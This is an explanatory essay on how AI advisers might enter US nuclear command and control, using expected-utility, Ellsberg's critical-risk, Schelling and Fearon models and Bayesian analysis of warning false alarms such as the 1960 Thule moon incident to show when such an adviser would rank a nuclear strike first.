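# AI advice on starting a nuclear war: expected utility, uncertain values and human control

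## Where could an AI adviser enter a nuclear decision?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state learns of a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and passes the order to its forces. An AI adviser is a computer system with no launch authority that assesses a situation or ranks options for the person who decides. The textbook way to rank options is by expected utility, which weights how good or bad each outcome is by how likely it is. Whether an adviser using this method would ever rank starting a nuclear war above holding back depends on the probabilities and values its designers put in, and reasonable people disagree about nearly all of them.

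Most of the public detail is about the United States. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the American network, from early-warning satellites and airborne command posts to simple phone lines. The armed services added them piece by piece from the 1950s on. The Pentagon gives the network five jobs: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and keeping them ready. All five are subject to the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. The requirement covers whether a valid order gets through, but not whether the order is wise, which is the question an adviser would address.

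### From the first warning to the order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) walks through the American process using an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites can detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it. The United States looks for agreement between independent kinds of sensor, because a single instrument can mistake something harmless for a missile. AI could classify signals at this stage, separating missiles from space debris or solar reflections. The result is, in effect, an estimate of the probability that the attack is real.

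Officers then assess the warning in a series of conferences over secure lines. The early ones weigh the sensor data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows, which links the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear deterrence. The time available is 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and only minutes for some missiles launched from submarines. In 1979 a training tape caused a false warning at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and the process stopped at a threat assessment conference.

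AI could do a different job at this stage by forecasting what the enemy intends and how it would respond to each American move. Hays pictures something like a wargame that runs in near real time on databases and intelligence reports.

The next stage is preparing the options. Planners keep a library of prepared operations, and STRATCOM can tailor others to the crisis, such as limited responses, attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces or signals of resolve. AI could draft further options or rank the existing ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where thirty nuclear and AI specialists discussed such uses. They rated planning, targeting and decision support as riskier places for AI than maintenance or early warning. They also noted that planning software would need a great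 deal of data based on fact rather than theory. Such data hardly exist for forecasting an enemy's response, because no nuclear-armed state has ever had to respond to a nuclear attack.

The president makes the decision, confirming their identity with codes from a card and picking an option. They may have to decide before anything has exploded. Launching after sensors report an attack but before it arrives is called launch on warning. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would do that, wait for the first detonations, or wait until the whole attack is over. Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM turn the decision into a short encrypted message. Crews check that the message is genuine, two people must act together to carry it out, and electronic locks on most of the weapons need the right code. These checks establish who gave the order but don't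 test the reasoning behind it. Bombers can still turn back after launch, but land-based missiles cannot.

### Advice and launch authority

Launch authority is the power to give an order that crews will treat as valid. The doomsday machines in films have this power, and governments mainly have such machines in mind when they pledge to keep humans in control. An AI adviser does not have launch authority, and the person who receives its advice can ignore it.

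An AI that only gives advice can still be dangerous. Hays sorts possible uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by risk. The highest-risk category includes machines that carry out a strike without human approval, and also crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time.

An imagined case shows why. A president has twelve minutes to decide. The planners have thirty options on file, and the system displays four of them, with one at the top and a line putting the probability of a real attack at 94 per cent. The president is free to choose any of the thirty, but in practice has seen only four, has read the top one most carefully, and has no time to ask what the 94 per cent is based on. Nobody has handed over any authority, yet a good part of the decision took place when the system selected, ordered and labelled what the president would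 see.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) treats this as central to the problem. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which he expects stress and haste to make worse. He adds that leaders may not even know that AI has influenced what they are told, because it could have entered several steps earlier, in an intelligence assessment that someone else wrote. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop wanted more psychological research on how people react to the way options are framed and arranged, with or without AI, which suggests that little is known about the effect in this setting.

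Some of the same participants, however, thought that AI could offset human bias and give leaders a more balanced analysis. Hays allows that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would leave more time for more people to confer, but others at the workshop expected quick analysis to encourage quick decisions and shorten the time available. The case for AI is most convincing for sorting signals, because engineers can check the software against real missile tests and space launches. It is much weaker for ranking options in a nuclear crisis, where there is no record of right answers to check against.

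### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Suppose a farmer must decide whether to pick her apples today or leave them another week to ripen. She rates a ripe crop at 100, an early crop at 70 and a crop lost to hail at 0. The chance of hail during the week is 20 per cent. Picking today gives her 70 for certain. Waiting is a gamble, and its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

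Wait: (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 0) = 80

Pick today: 1 × 70 = 70

Waiting comes out ahead. If the chance of hail were 40 per cent, waiting would fall to 60 and she should pick today. The general rule for any option *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if she takes option *a*. The "if" matters. The farmer's choice has no effect on the weather, but a military move does affect what the enemy does next, so each military option needs its own set of probabilities.

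The numbers represent how much the farmer values each outcome, which may not match the apples' weight or price. A farmer in debt might rate the early crop at 90, because it would still save the farm and only hail would lose it. With the same apples and the same 20 per cent chance of hail, the advice reverses, and she should pick today because picking scores 90 and waiting scores 80.

Only the differences between utilities matter. Adding 500 to every number in the first example makes the outcomes worth 600, 570 and 500. Waiting then scores 580 and picking scores 570, so waiting still leads by 10. Multiplying every number by ten increases the lead to 100 but doesn't change the order. The zero point is arbitrary, like the zero on a Celsius thermometer, so a score of minus one million for nuclear war would mean nothing on its own. To interpret it, we would need to know how far it lies below the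 score for, say, a lost conventional war, and how that gap compares with the gap between a lost war and peace.

### Strike and hold

Two options, *strike* and *hold*, are enough to show what drives an adviser's ranking. *Strike* means starting a nuclear conflict, and *hold* means not using nuclear weapons for now.

"Strike" includes a launch in response to a false alarm. The president who orders it believes it is retaliation, but if no missiles are in the air, the order starts the war. After a warning but before any detonation, the president can only estimate whether an attack is under way, and therefore whether the order would be retaliation or a first attack. Much of the later argument depends on that estimate.

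Hold differs from surrender because American missile submarines, the part of the force most likely to survive an attack, could retaliate afterwards if someone with authority were alive and able to reach them. Hold also leaves strike available ten minutes or ten days later, while a missile launch cannot be taken back. An adviser that scored only the immediate results of each option would miss the value of being able to decide later.

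The two-way comparison is a simplification. Leaders can also choose limited strikes, conventional attacks or diplomatic moves, and Hays wants interfaces that show them the trade-offs between scenarios instead of a binary choice. A tool meant for use would need to include those options, but two are enough to work out when the calculation favours nuclear war.

### AI in NC3 in 2025 and 2026

The AI that public sources describe in NC3 is mostly old and narrow. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a missile launch and its trajectory and send the result to human operators for validation. It also describes expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow problem, and Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one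 picture. Participants in the 2025 workshop also identified older, rule-based AI at several points in the American system, including early warning. They could not tell whether the government was considering generative AI, the family of models that includes ChatGPT.

Officials have said more about their plans. In October 2024 the commander of STRATCOM said in a speech that the command was developing AI-enabled, "human-led decision support tools" for complex and time-sensitive scenarios. In a 2025 statement he told Congress that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the 2018 nuclear posture review, which did not mention AI directly. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officers at a 2025 symposium spoke of faster decision cycles and of delivering orders quickly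 and securely. Yet Hays finds no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

Experts disagree about how far integration has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, though he thought its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". That seems to conflict with the workshop's finding, seven months earlier, that AI was already in parts of NC3. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI, since one group of experts includes decades-old warning software and another may not. The STRATCOM speech is harder to reconcile with Shanahan's claim, although the commander did not say that the new tools would be part of the formal decision chain.

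By 2026 the debate had shifted to how quickly AI was being integrated into nuclear systems. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" in the US defence department. Work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. It had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Isabelle Williams expresses more urgency in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September. In her view, integration is under way and already includes intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support.

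These two positions differ less than they seem to. Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities, while Williams describes everything that feeds into a nuclear decision, including systems that officers bought for other purposes. Her examples of applications already in use also come from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran. There is good public evidence of AI in conventional intelligence and planning, but little of AI in the nuclear decision itself. AI would most plausibly spread from conventional uses to nuclear decisions by the indirect route that Shanahan describes.

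Predictions from commercial forecasting tools might travel along that route. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an openly critical magazine piece, reports that the firm Rhombus Power holds a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making. It also reports that one of the firm's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, or whether the errors were missed attacks or false alarms. The Air Force contract also doesn't show that the product is part of NC3.

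The Pentagon's rules for certifying NC3 systems are secret, and the workshop's participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI. Even less is public about other nuclear-armed states. Shanahan notes that some of them separate nuclear systems from other systems even less clearly than the United States does.

No known public account describes an NC3 system with an explicit utility function. Secrecy makes this weak evidence that none exists, but sources describe systems that detect, merge, predict and suggest, and none reports a table of scores for the outcomes of a war. An expected-utility adviser is therefore, as far as the public record shows, only a design to analyse. But a system without such a table still needs a way to judge outcomes. Mishra and Reiner expect military AI to generate and evaluate several courses of action within seconds, which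 requires some standard of better and worse, even if no one has written it down. If the standard is written down as scores, a critic can change one number and see whether strike then ranks above hold.

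## When does the calculation favour striking first?

Three costs are enough to find the point at which the ranking flips. Let peace cost 0, let S be the cost of striking first (including any retaliation), and let A be the cost of suffering an enemy attack after holding. A cost is a utility with its sign reversed, so the adviser now prefers the smaller number. If the enemy attacks with probability *p* after the state holds, the expected costs are:

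Hold: (*p* × A) + ((1 − *p*) × 0) = *p*A

Strike: S

Strike ranks first when S is smaller than *p*A. Dividing both sides by A gives the condition

*p* > S/A

The ratio S/A is the break-even probability of enemy attack. In an invented example, S = 40, A = 100 and the chance of attack is 0.1. Holding then has an expected loss of 10 and striking has a loss of 40, so holding ranks first. Striking ranks first only if the chance of attack is above 0.4. These numbers are not estimates of the harm a nuclear war would do, and what such figures should count is a question about the utility function.

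An adviser that rates peace above every other outcome can still recommend war. At *p* = 0.5, it recommends a war with a loss of 40 because waiting has an expected loss of 50. The danger disappears only if S is at least as large as A, since *p* cannot exceed 1, so much depends on how much better it is to go first than to go second.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

The formula is a special case of one that Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, presented to the American Economic Association in December 1960. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) compared two options, Strike and Wait, for the United States and the Soviet Union, and called the break-even probability the "critical risk". He let peace take any value, because a state can be at peace and still be losing. If peace brings a loss of N, the threshold becomes (S − N)/(A − N).

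Ellsberg's main point was that a state may strike first even if it prefers peace. Under the typical conditions of his time, striking first was better than being struck, so a state that badly wanted peace might attack if it thought an enemy attack likely enough. The table keeps the chance of an enemy attack at 0.1 and changes one of the invented losses at a time.

| Situation | Peace (N) | Strike (S) | Attacked (A) | Break-even probability | Expected cost of hold | Ranks first |
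|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared example | 0 | 40 | 100 | 0.40 | 10 | Hold |
| Disarming first strike | 0 | 8 | 100 | 0.08 | 10 | Strike |
| Vulnerable forces | 0 | 40 | 500 | 0.08 | 50 | Strike |
| Bleak peace | 35 | 40 | 100 | 0.08 | 41.5 | Strike |

In the second row, S falls to 8 because a state that could destroy nearly all the enemy's missiles on the ground would face little retaliation. In the third, the state's own forces are so exposed that an enemy attack would leave it defenceless. The last row covers the kinds of setback Ellsberg listed, such as losses in a limited war, failing alliances or uprisings at home. The recommendation changes in all these rows even though neither side has become more likely to attack.

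The two sides' costs are also linked. Missiles that sit unprotected in the open raise their owner's A and lower the enemy's S, because they are easy targets. Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to put fixed, unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The Soviets could destroy these missiles without warning, so they would add little to the damage the United States could do after a Soviet attack. An analyst who looked only at that damage might still favour them, overlooking how much they would add to an American first strike. The Soviets would then have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack, and the American threshold would fall too. Ellsberg preferred forces that were hard to destroy but did little to improve a first strike, such as missile submarines.

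RAND analysts went on making this kind of comparison for decades. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) judged American and Soviet forces by comparing how bad it would be for a side to strike first with how bad it could be to wait and risk an enemy first strike. They were assessing which forces would make a crisis safer, whereas an expected-utility adviser would use the same arithmetic to tell a president what to do during one. Ellsberg was careful about this difference, writing that his framework was "in no sense a machine for providing answers", and at most a way to ask useful questions and test answers that people already had.

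### Von Neumann and the choice of period

The probability *p* must refer to a period, and the choice of period can decide the ranking. *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, an article in Scientific American, reports the physicist David Gross's estimate that the risk of nuclear war is about 2 per cent a year. If all of that were the risk of an enemy attack, *p* would be far below the break-even probability of 0.4 over one year but about 0.41 over 26 years, which would rank strike first. But because hold leaves strike available later, the adviser should compare striking now with waiting only until the next chance to decide, and count any rise in S in the meantime.

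According to Scientific American, John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory, advocated an American first strike because he was certain that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war. In 1950 he reportedly said, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not 1 o'clock?"

Von Neumann's position fits this calculation, whether or not he did it himself. If war is certain, *p* is 1, and strike ranks first whenever S is smaller than A. His urgency fits too, because Soviet retaliation would become more destructive as the Soviet arsenal grew. The weak point is his certainty that war would come. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which shows that war was not inevitable, though not that the risk was small. Von Neumann's mathematical skill did not prevent a bad estimate of *p*, and an adviser given the same estimate would make the same recommendation.

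### Do states that start wars calculate this way?

In his 1981 book *The War Trap*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that, roughly, leaders go to war when the expected benefits, less the costs, make fighting better than staying at peace. He tested this theory on historical wars. According to Entropic Thoughts' *War*, a blog summary of the book, 76 per cent of the states that started wars had positive expected utility for fighting, compared with 14 per cent of the states that didn't start them.

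That gap is striking for such a simple theory, but critics have disputed what it supports. In *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, a 1984 review, R. Harrison Wagner argued that the theory doesn't follow from Bueno de Mesquita's own assumptions. He also thought that the version tested in the book looked more like a rival theory that Bueno de Mesquita claimed to have discredited.

Even if the figures are sound, they don't show that the calculation gives good advice. They measure how many states that started wars had positive expected utility, but someone consulting an AI adviser would want to know how often attacking was the right choice for states with positive expected utility. Many of those states may have stayed at peace and done better for it. The record also includes no war that began with one nuclear power attacking another.

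### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but in a crisis it depends partly on what the enemy believes about the state doing the calculation. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980).

He began with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Between nuclear powers, one side's fear of attack gives it a reason to strike first, which gives the other side more to fear, until both sides' estimates of the chance of being attacked pass the break-even point.

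Schelling's first attempt to derive this spiral from rational choice didn't produce it. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through madness, error or misjudged motives. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. With a 20 per cent chance of irrational attack on each side, holding was worth more than attacking (0.64 against 0.4), so both sides held. When he raised one side's chance to 80 per cent, the other side did better by attacking. The side with the 80 per cent chance could foresee this, so it attacked as well.

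The switch came at 50 per cent in this example. Below that level, mutual fear added nothing to the original danger, and above it war was certain. Two calculating opponents who know each other's figures can therefore remain at peace just below the threshold until a very small change leads both to war.

The gradual spiral appears when a state's fear of attack makes it more likely to attack. Nervous people behave this way, and Schelling showed that a rational state with an imperfect warning system can too. A state that feels more threatened will launch on weaker evidence of an incoming attack. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch because of a false alarm, which gives the enemy more to fear.

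This can build up quickly. In an invented example, two countries, North and South, each start with a 10 per cent chance of attacking. Whenever one country's chance rises by a percentage point, the other loosens its warning criteria enough to add 0.8 of a point to its own chance of attacking by mistake. A scare raises North's chance by 10 points. South's then rises by 8, North's by another 6.4, and so on, until North's settles at about 38 per cent and South's at about 32. Both are below the 40 per cent break-even point in the shared example, though North's is only just below it. If each response is 0.9 of a point instead of 0.8, the chances rise towards about 63 and 57 per cent, and both pass the break-even point.

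First-strike advantages may be less dangerous than this. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions that ensure a crisis remains completely stable even though each side would gain by going first. His result is compatible with Schelling's account, in which calculating players refrain from striking as long as the original danger is low enough. It is less reassuring if the danger comes from warning systems that each side keeps adjusting.

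### Advisers on both sides

Two opposing states might both use advisers that apply the break-even formula. Both advisers recommend holding if each expects the other side to hold, but if each expects a strike, both recommend striking, because a loss of 40 is better than a loss of 100. Both pairs of expectations are consistent, and the formula doesn't determine which pair the advisers will have. Much would depend on the estimate of *p* each adviser started with, and on whether it interpreted the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack.

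An adviser that treats *p* as fixed would be especially risky, because it would miss its own side's contribution to the danger. Schelling's analysis suggests that having it model the enemy's response would only partly solve this problem. Two sides that understood each other's warning systems could still both settle on systems that reacted too quickly, because each gained some protection by making its own system more sensitive while the other side bore part of the risk.

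Both states would be better off agreeing to be slower, but such an agreement is hard to verify. Inspectors can count radars, but they can't easily see how long a government will wait to be sure. A break-even probability inside secret software would be just as hard to check. Schelling thought that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. He compared the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault, and said that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

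Software could make matters worse by running through several rounds of this reasoning before any official had time to call the other capital. It could also help by showing its users how close they were to the threshold and which of their own moves were pushing the enemy towards it, though both effects are conjecture.

### Fearon's case for a bargain

If war is so destructive, both sides should be able to find an agreement they prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) based his criticism of Bueno de Mesquita on this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Expecting to gain from fighting doesn't explain why a state fights, because an agreement could give both sides more. Many political scientists now start from the idea that war is a failure of bargaining, which an essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, calls the modern paradigm.

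Fearon illustrates the argument with two players who must divide $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player:

(0.5 × $100) + (0.5 × $0) − $20 = $30

Any split that gives both players more than $30 is better for both than fighting. More generally, let *w* be the first side's chance of winning, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two sides' costs of fighting, measured as shares of what is at stake. Both sides then prefer wars to be avoided through any peaceful division that gives the first side a share between *w* − *c*₁ and *w* + *c*₂. This range widens as the costs of war rise. If fighting cost each player $60, it would be worth −$10 to each, so even a player who got nothing from a settlement would do better than by fighting. A nuclear war would presumably be closer to this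 case.

The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that they can divide what they are disputing. Fearon must still explain why wars happen, and he finds two good reasons.

Leaders know things their opponents don't, and have reasons to lie about them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about its strength, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

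Good advisers might reduce this problem. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that when both sides are willing to fight, each should infer that it has misjudged their relative strength. Leaders seldom seem to do this. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a rival's firmness in a crisis had led a government to lower its estimate of its chances of winning. Software could make the correction every time. An enemy's willingness to fight is a reason to be less confident of victory, but when the motive is fear, it is also a reason to raise *p*, which strengthens the case for a pre-emptive strike.

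Fearon's other reason is that states may not be able to trust each other to keep a bargain. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop him. In the $100 game, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55, and no division of $100 can give both players that much. They would both prefer an even split to a fair fight, but neither can rely on the other to stick to it. Baliga and Sjostrom call a related problem the Hobbesian trap, in which a state that wants only security attacks because it fears its opponent will strike first.

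Fearon doubts that this kind of temptation often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 saw large advantages in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages usually contribute to war by leaving fewer workable bargains, which makes other problems more likely to end in war.

Fearon gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still can. Its rival can't credibly promise to limit its demands once it has grown stronger, so the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. This is the bleak peace in the table, and it can arise even if the rival isn't planning an attack. Fearon also considers disputes over things the two sides can't divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really problems of trust too.

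### Adding a third option

Fearon's criticism of Bueno de Mesquita applies equally to an adviser with two options on its menu. Raise the chance of attack in the shared example to 0.5. Hold now has an expected cost of 50, strike costs 40, and the adviser recommends nuclear war. Now add an offer for both sides to pull back their forces. Say that it requires concessions worth 5 and would reduce the chance of attack to 0.2:

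Offer: 5 + (0.2 × 100) = 25

The adviser now recommends the offer. The losses from striking and holding have not changed, and the adviser recommended striking before only because the offer was not among its options.

The same problem appears in Ellsberg's paper, where he said that Wait could stand for either a typical alternative to Strike or the best one. An adviser that scores hold as doing nothing and hoping is using a typical alternative, and possibly a poor one. Before it ranks strike first, it should compare strike with the best non-nuclear option anyone can think of. Ellsberg also said that a conflict between goals in his framework could be a signal to invent new alternatives.

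Adding options can also introduce errors, because each one needs its own estimate of how the enemy will respond. Dispersing bombers might reduce the loss from being attacked from 100 to 70. With the chance of attack still at 0.5, dispersal would have an expected loss of 35 and rank above strike. But if the enemy took dispersal for preparation for a strike and the chance of attack rose to 0.6, the expected loss would be 42 and strike would rank first again. Similarly, the offer to pull back ranks above strike only if the enemy believes it and keeps its side of the deal. If the chance of attack stayed above 0.35 despite the concessions, the adviser would still recommend striking first.

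## How does uncertainty about outcomes change the ranking?

So far the probability of attack has been a figure given to the adviser. After a warning, the adviser has to estimate it from sensor readings within minutes. Launching also can't prevent the attack if enemy missiles are already in the air. It can only save weapons that would otherwise be lost on the ground, and perhaps destroy some that the enemy hasn't yet fired.

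Let F be the cost of launching on a false alarm, which starts a nuclear war. Let M be the extra cost of failing to launch when the attack is real, over and above the damage that the attack does either way. If the attack is real with probability *q*, the expected costs, leaving out the damage common to both options, are:

Launch: (1 − *q*) × F

Hold: *q* × M

Launch ranks first only when

*q* > F/(F + M)

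With invented losses of F = 100 and M = 20, the threshold is 100/120, or 0.83, about twice the break-even probability of 0.40 in the shared example. It is higher mainly because launching now achieves much less. A state with submarines that would survive any attack has little to lose by waiting, so its M might be 5 and its threshold 0.95. A state with all its weapons in known, exposed places might have an M of 100 and a threshold of 0.5.

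Public descriptions of American policy express confidence in words, but this formula requires a number. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the president's "launch-under-attack" option depends on sensor data that indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". To apply the formula, an adviser would need to know whether "medium" is above or below 0.83.

### From an alarm to a probability

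A warning sensor can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, starts from these two errors and treats probability as a degree of belief, which each new signal should change. The rule for changing it is Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

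P(attack) is the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm sounded. P(alarm) covers true and false alarms together.

Most of an accurate sensor's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day without one, or about one false alarm every three years. In quiet times, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100,000 a day. Over 10 million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm is real is only about 1 per cent.

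In a severe crisis, the prior might be 1 in 100 a day. Over 10,000 such days there would again be 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about 10 false ones, so an alarm would be real with a probability of about 91 per cent. The same sensor reading therefore leads to advice to hold in quiet times and to launch in a crisis. With a threshold of 0.83, the advice changes when the prior rises above roughly 1 in 200 a day, and nobody can measure whether the true figure is 1 in 100 or 1 in 300.

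A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table assumes both sensors are equally good.

| Prior | First sensor alone reports | Both sensors report | First reports, second is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

Reports of an attack can seem independent when they come from the same source. In the 1979 false alarm, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulated attack appeared at the same moment on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. All three displays relied on one faulty source. The independent evidence came from the radars and satellites, which showed no attack.

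AI could lower the false-alarm rate in this calculation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reject false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. Yet if such software cut that rate by a factor of ten, an alarm in quiet times would still be real only 9 per cent of the time. The prior should reflect the political and military context, but Agahi doubts that AI systems have the context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

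Raising the prior in a crisis is reasonable, but people may also start to read the sensors differently. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that serious tension with Moscow could have made officials jumpier during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and that they might have launched bombers "or worse". An adviser that raised its prior because of the tension and also accepted weaker signals because of it would count the same evidence twice.

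### The moon over Greenland

The sensor's error rates are also uncertain. On 5 October 1960, NORAD received a warning at level five, the highest on its scale, because a radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon. The radar was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) and had begun operating days earlier.

In the popular version, the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives this figure, though he notes that accounts differ on whether the officers calmly checked the system or panicked. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" spreading over the continent. The 99.9 per cent figure is still in use, and the Russian outlet RTVI reports that the political scientist Nathan Orlando repeats it in an article on AI and deterrence.

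The 99.9 per cent figure does not appear in two official accounts of the incident: the Air Defense Command's own history (Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*) and a declassified Pentagon study (*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues). Both report that the system predicted no points of impact and that NORAD treated the alarm as false. Elsewhere, Ray gives a figure of 99 per cent for the share of missile raids that the completed radars were meant to detect, which is different from the probability that an alarm is real. The 99.9 per cent figure may have come from confusing the two, but this is a guess.

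Other details suggested that there was no attack. The echo took 20 minutes to pass from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, about half the time a Soviet missile would need for its whole flight. In *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, recalls that the angles and speeds didn't fit the computer's model of a threat. He is probably more reliable about the radar than about events at NORAD, because he describes its staff locking the doors of Cheyenne Mountain when the command centre was still at Ent Air Force Base.

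The prior may also have played a part. In 1961 the Hungarian-American newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó reported that Roy Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge that day, had asked where Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York, which made an attack seem inconceivable. The two official accounts don't mention this exchange and instead credit the missing impact predictions. If the exchange happened, Slemon used the kind of knowledge that a warning computer lacked, much as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

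The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and the atmosphere, but nobody had planned for the moon. Ray reports that after engineers fixed that problem, vehicles driving near the antennas caused false alarms, then test equipment, then satellites and their debris. Anyone estimating the false-alarm rate in September 1960 would have left out all of these causes. In the crisis example, raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent lowers the probability of a real attack from 91 to 50 per cent, which changes the advice from launch to hold. New warning software would presumably have unexpected problems of its own, which would be most dangerous to discover during a crisis.

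### Forecasts without a record

Engineers can count a radar's false alarms, but there is no similar record for forecasts of how an enemy would respond. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters can test their calibration against thousands of days, but forecasters of nuclear escalation cannot.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI for such forecasts anyway. He imagines that the United States has destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons, and that a model then gives these probabilities for China's response:

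| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

The figures are only an illustration, but they would be hard to check. If the 2 per cent were exactly right and the same crisis could happen fifty times, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that China never struck Hawaii. Fifty crises without a strike on Hawaii would therefore be poor evidence against the forecast, and in reality the same crisis won't happen even twice.

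These errors can change the ranking. Suppose the United States gains 8 from destroying the base and loses 100 from a nuclear response of either kind. The model's estimate is a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear response, which gives the raid an expected loss of 4. If the true chance is 6 per cent, the raid has an expected gain of 2, and we can't tell from experience which figure is closer to the truth.

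Peters reasonably replies that commanders have to anticipate the enemy's response with or without a model. Someone who orders the raid has already judged the nuclear risk acceptable, perhaps without putting a number on it, and a written estimate of 12 per cent at least gives colleagues something to dispute. He concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's responses better than people can, "then it's irresponsible not to use them", though he would treat the model as one input among several and leave the decision to humans.

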